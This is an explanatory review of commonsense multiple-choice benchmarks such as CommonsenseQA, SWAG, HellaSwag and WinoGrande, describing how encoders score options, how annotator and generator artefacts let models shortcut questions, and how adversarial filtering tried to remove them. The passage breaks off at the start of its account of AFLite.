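# Annotator artefacts and score ceilings in commonsense question-answering benchmarks

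## What is a multiple-choice commonsense test, and how does a model answer it?

A multiple-choice commonsense test is a set of short questions about everyday life, each with a few possible answers, that researchers use to measure how much ordinary knowledge a language model has. People seldom write this knowledge down because everyone has it. For example, someone who hears a lawn mower is probably near a lawn, and someone who drops food all over the floor will want to mop it up. Eight of the best-known tests date from 2016 to 2019. The format is practical because a program can mark a choice from a fixed list by itself, while grading free-text answers often takes human judges (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2022, *Two is Better than Many?*).

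*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents a typical test, with 12,247 questions. Paid online workers wrote the questions around related concepts from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday concepts. One question asks where on a river a person could hold up a cup to catch water on a sunny day, and the options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Waterfall is the answer key, the option that the dataset records as correct. The answer key is usually, but not always, right. The other four options are distractors. With five options, random guessing would get 20% of questions right, which is the chance level.

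*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano, and the model has to choose how the sentence beginning "She" ends. The four options have her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiling with someone as the music plays, watching the dancers from the crowd, or nervously setting her fingers on the keys. The last option is correct and came from a real caption, while a language model wrote the three distractors. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

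Six other tests have the same format:

- In the Story Cloze Test, from Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, the model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two closing sentences.
- HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) describe in *HellaSwag*, again has four endings, but for passages from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow.
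- WinoGrande, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, consists of sentences with a blank that one of two people or objects must fill: if Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, which of them had less time to get ready for school?
- Social IQa, by Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, pairs a short social situation with a question about motives, feelings or next steps, and three answers.
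- PIQA, by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, states a practical goal, such as making an outdoor pillow, and two ways of reaching it, here blowing into a tin can or into a trash bag.
- CosmosQA, by Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Cosmos QA*, has a paragraph from a personal blog, a question about something the paragraph leaves unstated, often a cause or an effect, and four answers.

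| Test | Options | Chance level | Human accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 12,247 |
| SWAG | 4 | 25% | 88% | 113,000 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 70,000 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 43,972 |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 37,588 |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | about 21,000 |
| CosmosQA | 4 | 25% | 94.0% | 35,588 |
| Story Cloze Test | 2 | 50% | 100% | 3,742 |

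The human scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Talmor and colleagues calculated theirs from 100 questions, taking a majority vote of five workers on each, so it has a standard error of about three points. The human score on the Story Cloze Test is perfect because Mostafazadeh and colleagues collected 13,500 cases and kept only those on which all three checkers accepted the right ending and rejected the wrong one.

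Test builders also divide their questions into a training set, which models may learn from, a development set for tuning, and a test set for the final score. The answer keys for the CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande test sets are not public, so many published scores come from the development set. *WinoWhat* (2025), for example, reports results on WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions for that reason.

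### Pretraining, encoders and fine-tuning

The strongest models in the papers that introduced six of these eight tests were encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The standard example is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). RoBERTa has the same design but uses more training data and more carefully chosen training settings, and DeBERTa is a later variant.

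Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, BERT does two exercises on unlabelled text, which consists of about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. In one exercise, software selects 15% of the word pieces and hides most of them, and BERT must predict the originals from the words on both sides. In the other, BERT receives pairs of passages and must predict whether the second followed the first in the source text, as it does in half the pairs. Neither exercise needs human labels. Any everyday knowledge BERT has before it is given a commonsense test comes from these exercises.

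Fine-tuning is further training on the benchmark's own training questions. It adjusts every parameter of the pretrained network but adds very few new ones, which makes the method attractive. For SWAG, Devlin and colleagues added a single vector, which in the larger version of BERT means 1,024 parameters on top of the existing 340 million, and went through the training questions three times. The risk is that the training questions come from the same production process as the test questions, so a model that sees 73,000 SWAG questions can learn what the dataset's right answers tend to look like, as well as what tends to happen after a woman sits down at a piano.

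### Independent scoring

An encoder only turns text into vectors, so it needs a procedure for choosing among five options. The usual one is independent scoring, which Ghosal and colleagues describe most clearly. For the river question, it works as follows.

1. Join the question to each option in turn, which gives five separate texts. A special marker opens each text and another separates the question from the option.
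2. Run each text through the encoder on its own. The vector at the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole text.
3. Reduce each summary vector to one number, the score s_i, by multiplying it with the vector that fine-tuning has added.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, with a formula known as the softmax:

   p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

5. In training, compute the loss, −log p_k, where k is the answer key, and adjust the network to make it smaller. In testing, pick the option with the highest score.

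Suppose the five scores come out as 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −1.

| Option | Score s | exp(s) | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterfall (key) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| bridge | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.30 |
| valley | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| pebble | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| mountain | −1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The model correctly picks waterfall, but the loss is still 0.70 because the key has only half of the probability. If the dataset had recorded bridge as the key, the loss would be 1.20. The slope of the loss is p_i with respect to a distractor's score and p_k − 1 with respect to the key's score, so training lowers a distractor's score more when the model gives that distractor a higher probability. With waterfall as the key, this question pushes waterfall's score up with a strength of 0.50, pushes bridge's down with a strength of 0.30, and barely changes mountain's.

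The model scores each option separately and combines the scores only in step 4. The encoder has no access to the word "bridge" while it processes "waterfall", so waterfall would score 2.0 whatever the other four options were. The softmax in step 4 keeps the scores in the same order, so it has no effect on the model's choice at test time. The ratio between any two options' probabilities also depends only on the scores of those two options. Waterfall is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as probable as bridge, and would remain so if pebble were replaced with lake.

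A person taking the test can compare two plausible options side by side and ask what separates them, but a model that scores each option independently cannot. It has to rate each option on an absolute scale, finely enough that the better of two acceptable answers scores higher. Training helps somewhat, because the loss compares the key's score with the distractors' scores thousands of times. The formula alone isn't enough to tell whether the lack of side-by-side comparison lowers accuracy much, so this has to be tested by experiment.

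Nearly all fine-tuned models of this period use this procedure. Ghosal and colleagues find it in BERT's handling of SWAG, in the handling of the Story Cloze Test by OpenAI's first GPT model, and in every multiple-choice task in the widely used Hugging Face software library. Bisk and colleagues list it among "standard best practices". Sap and colleagues use a scoring layer with two steps instead of one. Huang and colleagues add many components to relate the paragraph, question and answer, but they also process each candidate answer separately and combine the four scores in the same softmax. Because so many models share this method, a plateau they all reach could equally come from a fault in the method or in anything else they share, including the training questions.

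### Artefacts

An artefact is a pattern, left by the way a dataset was made, that lets a model predict the right answer without the skill being tested. Annotator artefacts come from the habits of the people who wrote the questions or options, while generator artefacts come from a language model that wrote the wrong options, as in SWAG. Both kinds are hard to spot by eye. Sakaguchi and colleagues observe that writers repeat their own strategies without noticing, and that the resulting pattern does not show in any individual question.

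The problem became widely known through a finding about a related task, natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then labels the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. It uses single words and pairs of adjacent words and ignores all other word order. The correct label depends on the premise, and always giving the most common label would score about 35%. Without the premise, the classifier still labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of MultiNLI's two test sets.

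The clues came from shortcuts that a hurried writer might take. To contradict a premise, workers used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. To write something safely true, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For the neutral label, they added a detail or a purpose, which made those sentences longer. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. The instructions may have prompted some of this, since the sample entailment in SNLI's guidelines mentions animals outdoors.

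Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into an easy part, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. Three leading models that saw both sentences scored 92% to 94% on the easy part of SNLI and 69% to 73% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts. That is plausible, but the split does not isolate artefacts cleanly. Some easy questions are easy for a legitimate reason, since a dog really is an animal. Removing the easy questions can also create new artefacts. For example, without the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

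*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the partial-input test, in which researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, then train a new model on the shortened training examples and score it on the shortened test examples. For a commonsense test, they usually remove the question.

A high score on such a test proves that a cue exists but, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, not that models given the full input use it. A low score proves even less, because the full input may still contain a cue. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which each premise is just the name of the correct label, and every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this version, but a model that sees the premise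 can score 100% by copying the label.

### Saturation and two kinds of ceiling

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum, or to each other, that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The measure is 1 when the two scores are equal and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than its standard error. They find nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated.

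The measure is lenient because it estimates the error from the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating. On a test of 1,225 questions, about the size of CommonsenseQA's test set, with scores near 90%, a gap of roughly four points between first and fifth place counts as high saturation. With the full number of questions, the gap would have to shrink to about 0.7 points. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching between the two methods hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks, but that only 18% of them stay in the same band.

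When models all score about the same on a test, there are at least two possible reasons, and the word "ceiling" is used for both. A model ceiling is a score that a given kind of model does not exceed, perhaps because it knows too little or because of the way it scores the options. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" when the top models are indistinguishable but still short of the best score the benchmark allows, and note that a new type of model may restore the differences. A test ceiling is a limit that the test itself sets for any model.

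A model can score higher than humans do. Bisk and colleagues thought it quite reasonable that models trained on large web crawls might one day pass the human score on PIQA, since verifying some of its answers takes a web search. Wrong answer keys, however, do impose a test ceiling. If five keys in every hundred were wrong, a model that always chose the truly correct option would score 95%. A model could exceed that limit if the errors followed a pattern that also appeared in the training questions.

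## What traces did the writers of CommonsenseQA leave?

The workers who wrote CommonsenseQA followed rules meant to stop a question from giving away its answer. But the rules applied to one question at a time, and ten people wrote more than 85% of the questions, so a habit that was harmless in a single question could become a pattern across a thousand questions by the same person.

### From ConceptNet to a finished question

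ConceptNet stores everyday knowledge as triples, which are pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as "gambler", CapableOf, "lose money". Talmor and colleagues first removed triples that would make poor questions, including those with a vague relation (RelatedTo), an easy relation (IsA), or two concepts with nearly the same spelling. They sorted the rest into about 43,000 question sets, each with one source concept and three target concepts that all have the same relation to it. For the source concept "river" and the relation AtLocation, the targets are "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

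A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw these four concepts but not the relation, and wrote three questions that mention the river. Each target had to be the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other two. The key to the question about catching water in a cup is waterfall. Another question asks where to stand to see water falling without getting wet, and its key is bridge. The third describes someone crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body, and asks where they are. Its key is valley, which is less obvious.

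Workers then added two distractors to each question. They picked one from ConceptNet, again with the same relation to the source concept, and made up the other. In the cup question, pebble came from ConceptNet and mountain from the worker.

Finally, two other workers tried to answer each question or marked it as unanswerable. A question stayed in if at least one of them chose the key. This check removed 15% of the questions. Talmor and colleagues also accepted writers only if at least 75% of their questions passed. They kept 12,247 of the 16,242 questions written, at a cost of $0.33 each, or about $4,000 in total.

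Several of these steps were meant to keep give-aways out. The shared relation matters most. When Talmor and colleagues swapped the distractors for random ones, the larger version of BERT scored 92.3%, against 55.9% on the real questions. The sets of three also make single words less useful as cues, because waterfall is the answer to one question and a distractor in the other two. In the first release of the dataset, with three options per question, OpenAI's GPT scored 66.8% when the training and test questions had different source concepts, but 54.8% when the questions were split at random. Talmor and colleagues suspect the random split is harder because a model that has memorised an answer about rivers goes wrong on the next river question. The worker's own distractor is an exception, since it is never the correct answer, and TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* warns that models using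 ConceptNet may be able to filter it out.

Writers also had to avoid words with a strong link to the answer, such as "open" when the answer was "door". For the first release, Talmor and colleagues checked for such links by running a web search for each question and option. They dropped a question if its correct answer appeared in the results much more often than the distractors. This removed almost 3,000 questions but changed GPT's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so GPT was probably not relying on associations that the search could detect.

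None of these checks compared a writer's questions with one another. There were 122 writers, and the ten busiest must have averaged more than 1,000 questions each. The 75% rule may also have made the group smaller by excluding people whose questions failed too often.

### How a slight habit becomes a cue

A writer's preference for a word can be very weak and still leave a pattern in a large dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show this with a simple model of a biased writer. Suppose that a task has two labels and that, in unbiased data, a certain word appears equally often with each. Whenever the writer comes up with an example that has the word and the less favoured label, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Half of the word's appearances had the favoured label to begin with, and a share r of the other half disappears. The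 favoured label's share of the word's appearances is therefore

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer discards one such example in ten, p is about 0.526 instead of 0.5. To find out whether a difference like this could be chance, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p̂ is the share observed in the dataset and n is the number of times the word appears. With 100 appearances, a share of 0.526 gives a z of about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000 appearances, z is about 5.3. That is high enough to count as a real pattern even when researchers test 28,000 words at once, as Gardner and colleagues did for SNLI. The bias itself is the same size in both cases. Collecting more questions in the same way only makes it easier to detect, and gives a model more examples to learn it from.

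In SNLI, the test picked out ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. A fine-tuned model had learned these associations. When Gardner and colleagues gave it only a single word, its probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low one.

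The argument assumes that no single word should predict the right label. That is reasonable for inference, where the label depends on how two sentences fit together. It is less clearly right for commonsense questions, because lawn mowers really are related to lawns. In CommonsenseQA, a correlation between a word and an answer could come from a writer's habit or a fact about the world. Word counts cannot separate the two, but a record of who wrote each question offers a way to do so.

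### Testing models on who wrote the question

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained such a record for CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MultiNLI. For OpenBookQA's multiple-choice science questions, workers received a scientific fact and wrote both the question and its distractors. All the experiments used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT.

| | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | MultiNLI |
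|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 11,096 | 5,457 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 132 | 84 | 380 |
| Share written by the busiest writer | 17.1% | 24% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy without writer's ID | 53.6% | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with writer's ID | 55.3% | 56.4% | 84.5% |
| p-value of the gain | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0000005 |
| Change in points, one unseen writer | −3.8 to +7.7 | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.0 to +4.6 |
| Change in points, five unseen minor writers | −9.5 to +6.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

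In the first experiment, Geva and colleagues put a code identifying the writer in front of every example. The code can only help if different writers' examples have different patterns. On CommonsenseQA it raised accuracy by 1.7 points, or about twenty more correct answers on a development set of roughly 1,200 questions. A gain at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The gains on the other two datasets are much less likely to be chance. The code may have added little on CommonsenseQA because BERT could already predict a question's writer from its text.

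A second experiment suggests that a model can learn to recognise who wrote a question. Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base to attribute each question to one of the five most prolific writers or to "other". In CommonsenseQA, those five people wrote about 70% of the questions, and the model's F1 scores for them ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. F1 combines the share of a writer's questions that the model identifies with the share of its attributions to that writer that are correct. A model that attributed every question to the most prolific writer would get an F1 of 0.29 for that writer. On MultiNLI, the scores were all below 0.5.

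Some of this recognition may have come from the subject rather than the style. The same worker wrote all three questions about the river, so if two of them are in the training set, the words "river", "waterfall" and "bridge" are enough to identify who wrote the third. A model that can recognise a writer also doesn't necessarily use that to pick an answer.

Geva and colleagues therefore tested BERT on writers it had never seen. For each of the five writers with the most questions, they trained the model on everyone else's questions, tested it on that writer's, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. If the model depended on knowing the writers, its accuracy should have fallen. On CommonsenseQA it fell for two writers, by 2.8 and 3.8 points, and rose for the other three, by 1.6, 4.2 and 7.7. Results for groups of five minor writers were just as mixed, and very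 noisy because each group had written less than 1% of the questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by at least 12 points for every such group.

Some people write easier questions than others, so a model may do well on an unseen writer in this comparison because that writer's questions are easy. In CommonsenseQA, holding out a writer also keeps the three questions of each set together, and the experiments by Talmor and colleagues suggest that this makes the test easier. Either effect could hide a real drop in performance from not training on the writer's questions.

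### Separating style from difficulty

The last experiment by Geva and colleagues deals with difficulty directly. They again held out one writer's questions, but then moved a random 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set. They removed the same number of other training questions to keep the set the same size. For the five busiest writers of CommonsenseQA, 10% is roughly 120 to 190 questions.

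Adding a few of a writer's questions to a training set of about 9,000 raised accuracy on that writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points for all five writers, on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA. This suggests that the low accuracy came from unfamiliar writing habits. If the questions were simply hard, a few more training examples should have made little difference, because the questions left in the test were on average as hard as before.

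On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because MultiNLI is far larger and no small group wrote most of it. Examples from one more writer help a model less when it has already trained on examples from hundreds of others.

This is the best evidence that writers left usable traces in CommonsenseQA, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. A rise of 10 points or more would put the scores on all five writers' questions above the score on a random split, even though the random split gives the model many more of their questions to learn from. This may be partly because a random split scatters the sets of three between training and test. Subtracting 10 to 20 points from published CommonsenseQA scores would therefore be wrong. Those scores come from a random split with the same prolific writers on both sides, so they probably include some benefit from training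 on their questions. Geva and colleagues did not identify which habits BERT had learned, but they recommend using different writers for the test set.

RoBERTa, a stronger encoder, has the same weakness. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, fine-tuned it on TVQA, a set of five-option questions about television clips, without showing it the clips. It still answered 48.9% correctly. They then took the ten writers who had written the most questions, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. For nine of the ten writers, accuracy was 1.7 to 20.6 points lower than when all ten appeared in both the training and test sets.

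Much of that fall, however, again reflects how difficult the questions were. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on one writer at a time, accuracy ranged from 24.6% to 90.0%. The writer at 24.6% also had the largest fall, yet RoBERTa scored higher on that writer's questions, 30.0%, after training on the nine others. The clearer evidence comes from two writers whose questions were easy to guess. RoBERTa scored 90.0% and 64.5% on their questions after training on the same writer's questions, but 73.8% and 48.9% after training on other writers'.

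### Habits that come from the instructions

Some of the writers' habits may come from the researchers, since crowd workers usually see a few sample questions before they begin and may copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this in 14 datasets, including CosmosQA, PIQA and WinoGrande but not CommonsenseQA. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the sample questions and counted how often it appeared in the questions workers then wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of the workers' questions.

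| Test | Most common pattern | Samples | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | "What" and an auxiliary verb, such as "What may" | 87.5% | 45.1% |
| PIQA | "How do" or "How can" | 66.7% | 43.7% |
| WinoGrande | "because the", "so the", "but the" and similar | 73.7% | 63.4% |

"How do I" is a natural way to begin a question about a practical goal, whatever the samples look like, so these figures alone don't prove that anybody copied. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions about how long events last, with and without sample questions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with samples and 38% of those written without. For a second task, about working out whom a text refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with samples and 8% without. The experiment is small, with each student writing five questions per task, but the differences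 are large and in the expected direction. The results also suggest that more than half of the "how long" questions written with samples would have used the phrase anyway.

To measure the effect on models, Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model that generates its answers as text, on six of the datasets, and a version of RoBERTa adapted for numerical questions on a seventh. When they trained the base version of T5 and the RoBERTa model only on questions with the common pattern, the average score over the seven datasets was 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. With the full training sets, the gap shrank to 4 points, and the larger T5 had a gap of 1.4 points on its six datasets. BART, a similar model, had a gap of about 5 points in both its smaller and larger versions. Questions with and without the pattern may also differ in difficulty, and the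 study didn't test the effect of moving a writer's questions into the training set.

A repeated opening is also a milder fault than a give-away word. "How do I" is the same whichever option is right, so a model can't use it to choose between them. It mainly makes the test narrower than the skill it is supposed to measure. It becomes an artefact only when the copied part differs between right and wrong answers, as may have happened with the sample entailment in SNLI's guidelines.

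### Shortcuts while writing

Other habits come from saving effort. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked 73 crowd workers to write difficult four-option questions about short Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225. They recorded keystrokes and working time, and looked for signs of shortcuts, such as putting the right answer first, taking it from the first or last sentence of the passage, copying the passage's wording, or reusing phrasing from one question to the next.

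To check whether these signs were related to how people think, Malaviya and colleagues gave 49 of the writers puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. Many people say the lamp costs $50, but it costs $25. Writers who showed more signs of shortcuts tended to do worse on the puzzles, with moderate correlations.

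Malaviya and colleagues also found that several deliberately handicapped models, including some that were not given the passage or the question, did better on questions by writers who took more shortcuts. The link was clearest for habits such as putting the right answer first or copying, and weak for working quickly, which is not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on the third of writers who took the most shortcuts and tested them on everyone else. When they ranked writers by a combined measure of shortcuts, accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.9% when the training writers were a random third. When they ranked writers only by their habit of reusing phrasing, accuracy did not fall. They conclude that models learn less well from writers who take shortcuts. But the model trained on these writers was tested only on questions by the more careful writers,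 which are probably harder, and this could also explain its lower accuracy.

Another comparison in the same experiment is more relevant to CommonsenseQA. Scores were 87.5% when the same people wrote the training and test questions, and barely lower, at 86.9%, when the test questions came from randomly chosen writers not seen in training. Malaviya and colleagues had asked each worker to write no more than 32 questions, so no one person's habits could have much influence on the training set. They also found no sign that writers took more shortcuts as they went on, but that might not hold for someone who writes a thousand questions.

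## Why did SWAG fall so quickly, and did filtering help?

SWAG combines existing video captions with distractors from a language model, and paid workers only checked the endings. It therefore had no prolific question writers whose habits a model could learn, and its artefacts come mainly from the language model that generated the distractors.

Zellers and colleagues chose this design because they knew what had happened to SNLI, and they also filtered the generated endings to remove give-aways. A new model came within two points of the human score in about two months.

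### How SWAG got its wrong endings

The captions describe YouTube clips and scenes from films. Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive captions and cut the second caption in each pair after its opening noun phrase, such as "She". To produce wrong endings, they used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. They trained it first on books and then on the captions, and it generated 1,023 different endings for each question. These were usually on topic but often made no physical sense. For example, after a man pours egg batter into a pan, in one wrong ending he stirs the dough into a kite.

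Many such endings are easy to tell from a real caption. Adversarial filtering is a procedure for finding the ones that are not. It starts with nine generated endings per question and then repeats these steps:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. Train a classifier on the training part to give real endings higher scores than generated ones.
3. For each question in the test part, find the easy distractors, meaning those that score lower than the real ending.
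4. Replace two of the easy distractors with unused endings that score higher than the ones they replace.
5. Stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

Suppose the real ending scores 1.2 and three of the current distractors score 1.5, 0.3 and −0.8. The distractors at 0.3 and −0.8 are easy because they score lower than the real ending. An unused ending that scores 0.9 could replace the one at −0.8, even though it also scores lower than the real ending. Because each round uses a new random split, the finished test should be hard for this type of classifier however the questions are later divided.

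The classifier in SWAG's filter combined four small models that together used an ending's length, its probability under the language model, the words it contained, and the order of its common words and parts of speech. Zellers and colleagues limited the filter to such stylistic features because style should not reveal what happens next in a video. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

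Workers then saw the real ending with five filtered ones, picked the best and second best, and marked any gibberish. They ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time, and in those cases it became the correct answer. When they ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, Zellers and colleagues also added a training question with the generated ending as the correct answer. These 25,618 questions make up about a third of SWAG's training set, and recognising human writing doesn't help a model answer them. But in the test set, the correct answer is always the real ending. After the first thousand questions, only one worker checked each question. The whole dataset cost about $23,000, or 20 cents a question.

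### From 59% to 86% in two months

Five workers voting together answered 88 of 100 sampled SWAG questions correctly, and one of the researchers answered 85. The best model in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%. It combined a network designed for natural language inference with ELMo, a pretrained model that predates BERT.

Zellers and colleagues warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", since their filter covered only style and only the second sentence. The filter worked well against word counts. The simple classifier fastText scored only 29.0% on SWAG, compared with 67.0% on SNLI without the premises. But a model based on ELMo scored about 43% on SWAG from the endings alone, well above chance, which was a sign that some artefacts remained.

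SWAG appeared in August 2018. In October, Devlin and colleagues reported test scores of 86.3% for the larger version of BERT and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT. The human score was based on only 100 questions, so BERT's result was statistically indistinguishable from it.

### What BERT learned from SWAG

In the paper that introduced HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues investigated this result by training and testing the larger BERT on altered versions of SWAG. In one version they removed the context, leaving only the four endings. In another they kept the context but shuffled the words within each ending.

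| Version of SWAG | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.7% |
| Words of each ending shuffled | less than 10 points lower |
| Context removed | 74.8% |
| Context removed and words shuffled | 60.4% |
| Chance level | 25% |

Even without context or word order, BERT did slightly better than the best earlier model had done with the complete question. Zellers and colleagues conclude that during fine-tuning, models mainly learn to detect differences in style.

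That may be a little too strong, because some wrong endings are implausible in any context. People don't stir dough into kites, for example, and "dough" and "kite" are an odd pair in any order. A model that rejects this ending may be using knowledge of the world. In the SWAG paper, workers explained why the right ending was better than a wrong one that the ELMo-based model had chosen. About 14% of their reasons were that the wrong ending was implausible whatever came before it, and 18% were that it was malformed. BERT scored 74.8% without seeing the situation that the question was about, and that score probably reflects a mixture of style and plausibility.

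Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, ran the same kind of test and found that BERT scored 70.0% without the context and 80.9% with it. Their scores are lower, perhaps because they used the smaller BERT, for which Devlin and colleagues report 81.6%. Reading through the data, they also found that generated endings still contained repeated words and other signs that a machine had written them. They accept that the extra 10.9 points show "some 'understanding'" of the situation. The gain shows that context helps, but it doesn't show how often BERT relies on it.

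BERT also needed more than 16,000 training questions to get close to the human score. Someone who already knew what tends to happen next would hardly need so many to understand the task. Pretraining still seems to have helped, since BERT overtook the ELMo-based model after only 64 questions.

What BERT learned from those examples did not transfer well. *CODAH* (2019) contains questions that people wrote to be difficult for models. A BERT model that scored 84.2% on SWAG scored 41.3% on these questions when SWAG was its only training data. The questions are harder, but that explains only part of the fall, because BERT reached 67.5% after training on other CODAH questions.

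### HellaSwag: a stronger generator and a stronger filter

To test whether SWAG's filter had failed because its classifiers were too weak, Zellers and colleagues ran adversarial filtering again with the larger BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's original LSTM generator, but it fell below 30% when GPT generated the endings. A filter can only choose from the endings it receives, and the LSTM seems to have produced too few that BERT could not recognise as machine-written.

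When Zellers and colleagues applied SWAG's old stylistic filter to endings from GPT, a better generator, BERT's accuracy fell only slightly. HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the distractors and the larger BERT to select them.

HellaSwag keeps the YouTube captions, drops the film captions and adds passages from WikiHow. Longer endings give the generator more chances to make a mistake, which makes machine-written endings easier for BERT to detect. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on WikiHow endings of one sentence, 40% on two and 50% on three. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, which they call a "Goldilocks zone", where the generator's mistakes are obvious to people but not to models.

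The shorter captions fell outside this zone. Before any human checking, people chose the right WikiHow ending 93.5% of the time but the right caption ending only 60% of the time. Many of the selected distractors were presumably plausible endings that counted as wrong only because a machine had written them. Workers replaced such endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%. Zellers and colleagues then kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions with the highest agreement. HellaSwag's human score of 95.6% is partly due to this selection.

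| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| BERT, smaller version | 81.6% (development set) | 40.5% |
| OpenAI GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| ELMo-based model | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| Humans | 88% | 95.6% |

The new test was much harder than SWAG for every model but easier for people. BERT scored 49.7% on activities and topics that had appeared in its training questions and 45.0% on new ones.

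Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on the other. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag and only 28% on the WikiHow part, which they take as a sign that SWAG had required little general commonsense. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since they had selected HellaSwag's distractors for being difficult for BERT. Training on HellaSwag and testing on SWAG is a better check, because SWAG's distractors had not gone through a BERT filter. BERT scored about 15 points lower on SWAG this way than when it was trained on SWAG. It still scored 69% on film captions, which HellaSwag doesn't contain, so it had learned something that was not specific to one dataset.

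### AFLite and WinoGrande

People wrote all of WinoGrande, so its artefacts are annotator artefacts, and there are no spare distractors to swap in. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore designed AFLite, a lighter form of adversarial filtering that removes whole questions.

WinoGrande follows the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts. The problems come in pairs, called twins, that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A model that responds only to the words the twins share will give the same answer to both and get exactly one right.

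Sakaguchi and colleagues paid workers $0.40 for each pair of twin sentences. To encourage variety, they had writers take a word from a random WikiHow article and use it in both sentences. The twins had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 of 77,000 passed.

AFLite then works in rounds:

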